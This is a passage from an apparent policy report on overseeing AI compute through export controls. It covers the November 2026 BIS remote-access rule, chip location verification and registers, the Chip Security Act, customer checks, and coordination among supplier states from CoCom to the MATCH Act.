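This rule came closer than any other BIS has issued to the fourth premise of the argument for oversight, that supplier states can require buyers to accept supervision as a condition of sale. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the intended beneficiaries as those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". The conditions mostly concerned where chips were and who could access them. A validated company in Brazil would have had to keep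 its data centre secure, but could have trained nearly any model in it.

In comments filed in April, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the framework's "country-by-country quota system", which applied regardless of what a buyer wanted the chips for or how many it planned to link together (SIA 2025). Cloud companies with projects in Malaysia, Brazil and India also lobbied against the framework, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*.

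### Eighteen months on the books without enforcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that BIS would rescind the framework and that officials were not to enforce it in the meantime. Legally, the announcement was only a promise, though many accounts treat it as the end of the framework. Most of the text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026.

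The delay left companies to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring a rule that formally still existed, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to determine whether the press release counted as a rule. BIS sent a draft replacement for White House review in February 2026 but had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Reuters reported that the draft raised the possibility of requiring foreign governments to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees in return for exports of 200,000 chips or more.

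A drafting accident also cast doubt on the licence requirement for Chinese companies' overseas sites. The requirement dated from 2023, but the framework had moved it to another part of the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. Once BIS stopped enforcing the framework, exporters could argue that the requirement had lapsed with it. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that it still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knew how many chips exporters had shipped in the year before the guidance, and that data centres could keep using them.

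### What the November 2026 rule contains

The next rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50), dealt with renting access to chips. It is an interim final rule that went on public display on 16 November and took effect on publication three days later. Because of an executive order on terminology, it uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

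Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the US Bureau of Industry and Security thinks chips are likely to be diverted. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files the required reports. An exporter can therefore supply a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but needs one to supply a Malaysian competitor.

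Another part requires a licence when the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute, directly or indirectly, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as more than 12 million TPP in total, either in one data centre or across several that operate as one. BIS decides these applications case by case.

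That is about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, they would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's extra duties begin, and more than 50 years to match the training of Grok 4. The threshold therefore allows much ordinary business but covers anyone who rents enough chips to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

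Data centres that already provided this much compute to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt.

Early press reports misstated where the rule applies and when it takes effect. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, placed the affected data centres in arms-embargoed nations. The rule actually covers data centres "wherever located" if the customer is headquartered in an arms-embargoed nation. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the whole rule would take effect in 90 days, but that period applies only to data centres with existing Chinese customers.

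BIS (2026) issued the rule, but its press release says the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The rule is still binding, but its unusual origin may help explain why lawyers are already questioning parts of it.

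### A Malaysian data centre, before and after

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre with 4,000 H100s, and a developer in Beijing rents 2,000 of them to train a language model. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, so American law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule.

At the start of November 2026 the arrangement was lawful. The buyer was Malaysian, and BIS was not enforcing the framework's worldwide licence requirement. The rental sent only data across a border and fell outside the regulations, because BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Separate controls on weapons and military uses still applied. The Beijing developer would have needed a licence to buy the same 2,000 chips and put them in the same building.

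BIS has had authority over the rental since 19 November. The 2,000 chips total 31.6 million TPP, more than twice the threshold, so the Malaysian company has until 17 February to obtain a licence. If BIS refuses, the company can end the contract, reduce it to about 760 chips, or continue without a licence and risk losing its future supply of chips.

Small changes to the facts alter the result:

| Case in Malaysia | Early November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
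|---|---|---|
| New H100s for a Malaysian-owned site with no Chinese customers | Licence requirement not enforced | Licence needed |
| New H100s for an American-owned site with no Chinese customers | Licence requirement not enforced | No licence, but the exporter must report |
| Chinese developer buys 2,000 H100s and installs them | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Chinese developer rents 2,000 H100s from either owner | No licence | Licence needed |
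| Chinese developer rents 500 H100s, the site's only such customer | No licence | No licence for the rental |
| Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s to recommend products | No licence | No licence for the rental |

American ownership removes the need for a licence to ship chips to Malaysia, but the new control on Chinese customers still applies. A Malaysian company can't avoid that control by serving local customers first and adding a Beijing developer later, because American export law counts a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that the control applies to such changes even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

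BIS can regulate cloud computing this way without quite reversing its earlier opinions. Renting out a chip is still generally not an export, but the chip is now being put to a use that requires a licence. This reasoning is weakest for chips that were already in place and serving Chinese customers, since neither their location nor their use has changed. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements "contestable".

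Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department direct authority over remote access to controlled items, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026. An earlier version also passed the House but stalled in the Senate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports bipartisan support for the bill but resistance from industry and foreign governments.

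### Refusal, information and conditions

This body of law most reliably gives the United States the power to withhold new chips from a country, a company or a type of use, even when no American has handled the chips. The power is strongest over buyers who expect to need more chips, and weaker over operators that have all they want or can get them from smugglers. BIS cannot shut down the machines of an operator that ignores the 90-day deadline. But world compute is growing so fast that a data centre that can't buy more chips will soon have only a small share of the total.

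BIS also gets information through the law, from licence applications, certificates and exporters' reports. The November rule also requires data centres, foundries and exporters to find out who owns their customers. BIS therefore learns mostly who is using chips and how many. If an operator investigates properly and tells the truth, BIS can learn that a Beijing company rents 2,000 chips through a Singapore reseller, but it does not learn what the company is training. The recommender exception depends on that knowledge, because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day.

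Conditions are the most flexible of the three. BIS can attach them to a single licence or, as in the Diffusion Framework, to a whole country's supply. They need not concern safety, as the abandoned plan to ask for investment in American data centres shows. BIS can also direct them at governments, as in the November rule, where it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system.

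For worldwide oversight of AI computing, the law's largest gap is in whom it covers. Above its threshold, the November rule requires a licence for nearly all computing done for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, with an exception for recommender systems. It requires no licence to rent the same chips to an American or French developer, even one training a more dangerous model. The Diffusion Framework reached further and also controlled the export of some finished models' weights, the numbers that training produces, but BIS removed that control along with the caps. The United States also makes these rules alone, so Taiwan and South Korea have no vote on them, and a new administration in Washington can drop them within months. A government that began negotiating in January 2025 to double its chip cap would have seen the cap removed by mid-May.

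## Turning the power to refuse chips into oversight of their use

When a supplier state licenses a sale, it learns who is buying the chips and where the buyer promises to install them, but it learns much less afterwards. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export. To oversee how people use the chips, a state would have to add the tools in this table.

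| Tool | What goes in | What the overseer learns | Who must cooperate | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production count | Factory and packaging output, customs data | How many chips exist | Chip makers and their governments | Customs analysis deployable, full production controls near-term |
| Register of owners | Serial numbers, sales, resales, scrapped chips | Who should have each chip | Every owner | Near-term |
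| Location check | Timed replies from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Chip designer and operator | Near-term in software |
| Customer check | Identity, ownership, stated purpose | Who rents the compute | Cloud providers | Near-term |
| Training report | The developer's own compute figure | Which large models are in training | Developers | Deployable |
| Inspection | Visits to data centres and factories | Whether declarations match the equipment | Operators and host governments | Deployable |
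| Penalty | Evidence of a breach | Nothing, but others have a reason to comply | Supplier states and cloud providers | Refusing chips or accounts deployable, remote shut-off needs research |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into four grades: currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development, and speculative. Ansari based the grades on published work rather than tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The mature tools mostly show who has chips. Meters inside the chip and cryptographic proofs of what a developer trained would reveal more about how chips are used, but both still need research.

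### Counting new chips and finding old ones

In a chip register, each advanced AI chip has a unique identifier that follows it from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. The overseer can then check a balance:

missing chips = chips made − chips registered − chips scrapped

Suppose factories make a million chips, and owners register 970,000 and report scrapping 10,000. The missing 20,000 are 2 per cent of the total but enough for a frontier training run. A register therefore has to be almost complete before it can rule out a secret project.

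The number of new chips is the easiest part to establish. According to a count Ansari cites, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips finer than the 14-nanometre generation in 2023. TSMC packages most AI chips. A few teams of inspectors could therefore watch nearly all new supply. Once sold, though, a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Barnett also warns that governments expecting future restrictions might stockpile chips before a register begins.

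A register covering only new production would leave out millions of chips already installed, although their share of the total will shrink as new ones arrive.

### Checking where a chip is

An overseer can check a chip's location from a distance by timing a signal. In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key held in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than

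d = c × t ÷ 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and t is the round-trip time. If a server in Singapore gets its answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is some 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network also causes delay. An operator can therefore make a chip seem farther away than it is, but can make it seem nearer only by extracting its key and answering from another machine close to the server.

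IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that software alone could verify a chip's location fairly cheaply on existing kinds of chip. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

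In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview by Tavenner (2026), Jacob Feldgoise explains how he and other CSET researchers compared ping-based verification with the alternatives. They considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, and asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification did. The researchers still recommend inspections for following up suspicious results. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than any forecast of how many chips either would catch.

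In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's own staff had told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

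On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are cloud companies that buy GPUs mainly to rent them out. The software uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are at their authorised locations, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). By Stanford HAI's count, 100,000 GPUs would be less than 2 per cent of the world's AI compute even if each were worth three H100s. Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) reports that Nvidia will also send inspectors to sites. The company will appoint a compliance chief who answers to the chief executive and the board, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims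 to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). Nvidia has not said when the software requirement will start.

### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can drop its own requirement at any time. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make such checks a legal condition of exporting chips listed under 3A090 and 4A090. Supporters see it partly as a way to make up for BIS's shortage of staff and money, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes as severe.

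*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" for verifying whether someone had illegally diverted them. Exporters could use software, firmware, hardware or physical checks, and the Commerce Department would decide which methods qualified. Companies would also have to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of a forbidden destination, or when they found signs of tampering.

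The one-year deadline looks achievable. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that governments could put in place in about that time. Stronger mechanisms would take longer under the bill, because the department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the bill allows "periodic" audits, which an operator might see coming. If the date is predictable, the operator may move the chips before inspectors arrive.

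An optional clause in the bill would let the department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. If the department used that power, the United States would have something close to a register of owners for the chips under its export law. But the bill targets diversion, so a chip in an approved Malaysian data centre would pass the check regardless of what it was being used to train.

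Supporters have tried to get the bill through Congress by attaching it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. When lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add it and two other measures aimed at China, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the package for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

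*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. The other two bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. None of the three had become law by 4 December. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would go beyond tracking chips to controlling who may run them. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would be checked before the chip could connect.

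### Customers and training runs

A chip's location is weak evidence of who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a better reason to combine location tracking with checks on customers than to abandon tracking, which is the conclusion the article draws.

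A cloud provider can run a know-your-customer check, as banks do, to establish who a customer is, who ultimately owns it and what it wants the chips for. The provider can then count the chip-hours the customer uses. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes some 7 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed, or about a month on 10,000 chips. A provider could alert the overseer when a customer reached half that many chip-hours, without looking at the customer's code or data.

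But a customer who divided the run equally among three providers would not trigger an alert at any of them. The providers would have to pool their records to catch this. Ansari cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, could in theory have disguised the work as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations.

Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from providers' records of power use, network traffic and processor activity. It was 95 per cent accurate across ten model designs, but at that rate it would still misjudge about one job in 20. No one has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

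Customer checks became much more common in November 2026. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the new BIS rule obliges data centres to find out who owns their customers, and that Nvidia plans to apply the rule's remote-access provisions to GPU servers worldwide. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia also demands a list of a neocloud's customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates chips, and that it can take chips back if the data centre they were meant for runs late. The repossession clause seems to serve Nvidia's business, but an overseer could use a similar one as a penalty. Neoclouds want scarce chips badly enough to hand over these lists without any law requiring it. But the information then belongs to Nvidia, and a government would need Nvidia's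 cooperation or a legal order to see it.

Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on developers to report the compute used in large training runs and have no independent technical way to check the figures. A developer could also train a large model privately, use its answers to train a smaller one, and report only the smaller one, which might fall below the legal threshold.

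### Inspectors and meters

Inspectors can check these declarations against the equipment by counting chips, reading serial numbers and looking at electricity bills, and no technical obstacle prevents this. Looking at a rack of chips does not reveal what it computed last month, however. A more demanding audit would add destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring designed to catch deliberate deception, but Ansari reports that this is not yet feasible.

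A meter inside the chip might provide a record. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but they were designed for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's firmware. One proposed alternative puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that goes in and out of the AI chip. Another spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip itself. Each circuit allows a set amount of computing, then shuts down its part of the chip unless it receives a new cryptographic licence. Ten thousand such circuits of about 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

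No working prototype of such a meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four years for wide deployment, so a project that began in 2027 would finish between about 2032 and 2035. A government with a good chip laboratory could probably defeat the protections on individual chips, though doing so for thousands would be impractical. Ansari therefore thinks designers should aim to make tampering detectable rather than impossible, as nuclear safeguards do, though someone would still have to inspect the chips in person.

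### Everyday use and military sites

A large training run typically uses thousands of connected chips for weeks, which leaves traces in electricity use, heat and cloud records. Everyday use of a finished model needs only a few machines, so an overseer who wanted to monitor it would have to register even small clusters and find out what people were doing with them, which could expose private and commercial work.

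Training is also hard to undo. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett points out that a state that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to other states that no copies remained. Preventing the training run avoids that problem. But the distinction between training and use is becoming less helpful, because some models give better answers when they compute for longer. Ansari found no comprehensive proposal for overseeing compute used in this way.

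Military data centres would probably not be inspected at all. Barnett expects that states may keep inspectors out of them and out of classified research programmes, and even a state with nothing to hide would then have trouble proving it. In a scheme run by the supplier states, the most important gap in inspection could be in the United States, which hosts about three-quarters of AI compute. Other countries would have to take its word for what its classified sites were doing.

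### The H20 dispute

If a foreign government can track or switch off a chip, buyers have a reason to buy other chips. In 2025, suspicion alone of such features became an issue in China over the H20, a weakened data-centre chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to stay within American export limits. The US government halted sales of the H20 in April and said in July that it would let them resume.

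On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, as the Chip Security Act had proposed that May. It also said that unnamed American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technology as mature.

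Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that a built-in "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers, unlike optional software under the user's control. According to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), Reuters reported the same month that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips. The devices were not a feature of Nvidia's chips, but the news is unlikely to have reassured Chinese buyers.

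Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia had told investors that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025 if political obstacles eased, but it sold about $50 million.

Fear of tracking explains at most part of the shortfall. Beijing also wanted customers for Chinese chips, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said on television that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best product. The regulator published no proof of a backdoor, but a bill that Congress had not passed gave it a public reason to question an American chip.

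CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would make buyers around the world lose trust in American technology. The answer probably depends on what else those buyers can get. Chinese companies could turn to Huawei, with their government's encouragement. A Malaysian neocloud whose customers want Nvidia chips has less choice, and will probably install Fleet Intelligence.

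## Whether the supplier states can act together and withstand retaliation

A buyer has reason to accept inspections in return for chips only if no other seller offers easier terms. The supplier states would therefore have to keep to the same terms even when one of them could profit by offering easier ones, and even when China punished them for refusing to do so.

### Why each supplier is tempted to sell

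Cartels, groups of sellers that agree to hold back supply, face the same difficulty. All the members gain if everyone keeps the agreement, but each gains more by selling while the others hold back.

Suppose two states make similar chipmaking machines, and a third country wants to buy them. If both sell, each earns 4. If only one sells, it takes most of the other's customers and earns 7. If both refuse, neither earns anything, but each gains security it values at 6 because the third country's chip industry stays behind. If only one refuses, neither gains this security, because the other state still supplies the machines. Each cell gives the first state's payoff, then the second's.

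| | Second state refuses | Second state sells |
|---|---|---|
| First state refuses | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| First state sells | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

The first state does better by selling, whether the second refuses to sell (7 instead of 6) or sells (4 instead of 0). The same is true for the second state, so both sell and get 4, although each would get 6 if neither sold.

The agreement can hold if the two states face this choice every year and if, once one sells, the other would sell from then on. A state that breaks the agreement would then gain 1 in the first year and lose 2 in every later year. But this only works if each state can see what the other sells and expects the arrangement to last.

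Outside pressure changes the sums too. Let p be a penalty that a powerful ally imposes on a state that sells, and r the cost of the third country's retaliation against a state that refuses. A state whose partner is refusing will then refuse as well only if

6 − r > 7 − p, which means p > 1 + r.

Each unit of retaliation (r) raises the necessary penalty by one unit. If the partner is already selling, the penalty has to exceed 4 + r, so rebuilding a broken agreement is harder than keeping one going.

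These payoffs are invented, and real governments may disagree most about the security gain. A government that valued that gain at 3 would prefer that everyone sold, and would need compensation to join. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States has to acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies.

Supplier states are tempted to undercut each other only where their companies make substitutes. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, so the Netherlands could refuse them to China without help from other states. It stopped granting licences in 2019, three years before the American controls on chipmaking equipment. The difficulty with EUV controls is that ASML loses the sales while every ally shares the benefit. Japanese companies do compete with ASML in older lithography machines, which print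 with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. American and Japanese companies compete in etching tools, and South Korean and American companies compete in high-bandwidth memory.

### From CoCom to the 2023 understanding

During the Cold War, the United States and 16 allies kept arms and technology with both civilian and military uses from the Soviet bloc through an informal body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* describes how members reviewed common lists and coordinated their licensing. Membership was voluntary, but under the Battle Act of 1951 the United States threatened to end military, economic and financial aid to any country that allowed controlled exports to the bloc. Many members depended on that aid. Today's supplier states have no comparable dependence, though they need American technology and access to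 the American market.

CoCom dissolved after the Soviet Union fell. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Every member must agree before an item joins the control list, and Russia has vetoed updates since 2022. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* notes that items can usually be added only once a year, and that an addition can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances. The founding document rules out controls aimed at any one state or group of states. Each government decides for itself whether to license sales of listed goods, so members can undercut one another without breaking any rule.

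The United States therefore acted alone, outside Wassenaar, when it restricted chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022. The restrictions covered 11 types of machine that had no foreign substitute. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, China by itself would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment, but Dutch or Japanese help could have cut that to a year or two. Dutch and Japanese companies had stayed out of some American specialities because development would have cost billions for a small share of the market. The American firms' exit from China would have given them a large market without American competitors. The US government took this risk partly because Chinese firms were buying equipment as fast as they could, and partly to show its allies that it would bear the costs first.

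In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of their advanced lithography machines and to stop their companies from replacing the withdrawn American products. Some officials called it an "understanding", and the parties kept the terms secret, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. Japan then required licences for 23 types of equipment, and the Dutch government published a licensing rule that June.

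But Dutch licensing did not cover some older DUV machines until September 2024, 20 months after the three governments reached their understanding. Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime and, as Just Security reports, have used the machines to make more advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes.

### What allied law allows

Legal differences caused part of the delay. American officials can choose among several kinds of export control, while most allies' systems grew out of treaties against weapons of mass destruction. CSIS compared the powers each government had in early 2025.

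| Power | United States | Allied supplier states | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control goods outside the multilateral lists | Yes | Generally yes | Yes |
| Refuse named companies | Entity List | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in limited cases; the EU only through sanctions | Yes, with its own version of the Entity List |
| Refuse certain uses | Yes, including making advanced chips | Mostly weapons and military uses | Any use that endangers national security or interests |
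| Control goods made abroad | Yes | No close equivalent | Yes |

Compute oversight requires a state to let a company buy machines only while the company submits to inspection. America's allies can more easily block sales of a type of machine to everyone, or license each sale. China has passed at least five laws since 2020 to strengthen its economic weapons, and its legal powers now resemble America's more closely than the allies' powers do.

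CSIS attributes only part of the gap to law. Most allies could do more with their existing powers, but they lack enforcement staff or are unwilling to act. Taiwan is due to get a stronger legal tool because its reciprocal trade agreement with the United States obliges it to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations, in return for better terms in the American market. Since most new AI chips come from Taiwan, this agreement may improve enforcement more than a much larger alliance would.

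### Pax Silica

The United States also tried the larger alliance, launching Pax Silica in December 2025. This group of governments aims to secure the supply chain from minerals to finished AI systems. Christopher Cytera, writing for the think tank CEPA, lists the founding partners as Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, attended only as guests. Cytera thinks Washington chose its partners more for political alignment than for their place in the chip industry, and finds their commitments vague.

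The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) reports that members sign a non-binding declaration that does not commit them to payments or export restrictions. The United States has set up a $250 million fund for infrastructure and minerals. The European Commission, Germany and Greece have also joined, and an American official said that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would follow.

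A group like this can share information and pay for mines. It does little to deter a member from selling to a buyer the others have refused, because the sale would break no obligation and carry no agreed penalty. New members without a chokepoint make the group more representative but don't add to its power to refuse buyers. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, announced his country's entry during a visit to Washington, where he was also lobbying against an American bill aimed at ASML.

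### The MATCH Act

That bill is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim introduced in April 2026. It would add the missing penalty. If allies did not match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China by a set deadline, the Commerce Department would claim authority over their companies' exports under the foreign direct product rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* gives the deadline as 150 days, while Just Security gives 240 days for the version that a House committee approved in late April.

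American senators complain that their country refuses to sell while others sell. US restrictions are stronger than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last", according to a statement from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026). The Dutch object that a foreign parliament is deciding what a Dutch company may export. Both complaints are accurate and fit the payoff table. The United States is in the worst cell and proposes to leave it by making selling less attractive to the others.

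The bill would also restrict the servicing of machines already in Chinese factories, which may be its strongest provision. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron station full-time engineers at customers' factories to maintain and recalibrate machines. Some experts think that without these engineers, all of China's most advanced tools would stop working within a year. If so, refusing service is one of the few ways supplier states can act on equipment they have already sold, though it would disrupt only the production of new chips and leave finished ones running.

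China accounted for about 30 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, or nearly €10 billion, according to Manufacturing Dive. The share has since fallen to about a fifth. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. ASML could survive that, but it is a large sum for one ally to give up because another tells it to.

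China has made it riskier for foreign companies to comply with American export controls. Under regulations of April 2026, its government can forbid foreign companies operating in China to comply with foreign laws that it considers improperly extraterritorial. ASML could then be unable to follow American law without breaking Chinese law, or Chinese law without breaking American law. Just Security suggests that allies adopt the same controls as their own national law, so that the United States would not need its extraterritorial rule and China would lose its ground for invoking the regulations. This would do more to resolve the legal conflict than to prevent retaliation. In 2022, when the Dutch were moving towards the American position by their own choice, China's ambassador in The Hague warned that this would "not be without consequences".

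Congress has narrowed the bill slightly since April, and its sponsors have tied it to the annual defence bill, but by 8 December 2026 its inclusion was in doubt. Senator Ruben Gallego said that the chip bill was too broad and might slip into 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against it, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had insisted that allies agree on export controls through consultation. A senior European official told reporters that the White House had described the bill as Congress's own initiative.

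### Whether Washington keeps one purpose

A state that punishes others for selling has to refuse sales itself. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200. The H200 has about the same processing performance as the H100 but more and faster memory.

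BIS requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and it limits a company's shipments to China to half of what the company ships to American customers. The exporter also has to show that the sale will not leave American buyers short and that the customer screens its own users. These conditions mostly protect American supply and keep chips from military users. A civilian Chinese developer that met them could train almost any model.

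The United States was meanwhile asking its Pax Silica partners to coordinate their own controls. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by CEPA, called this "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." The fee also gives the US government a financial interest in approving sales, and a Dutch minister might reasonably raise this when Washington asks ASML to give up sales of its own.

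By November 2026, cabinet members were disagreeing in public over Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it takes American export law seriously. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that his department and three others had wanted the company on the Entity List for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". Bessent also said Trump had made clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100, according to *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026). That appears to conflict with the January rule, which allows BIS to approve the H200.

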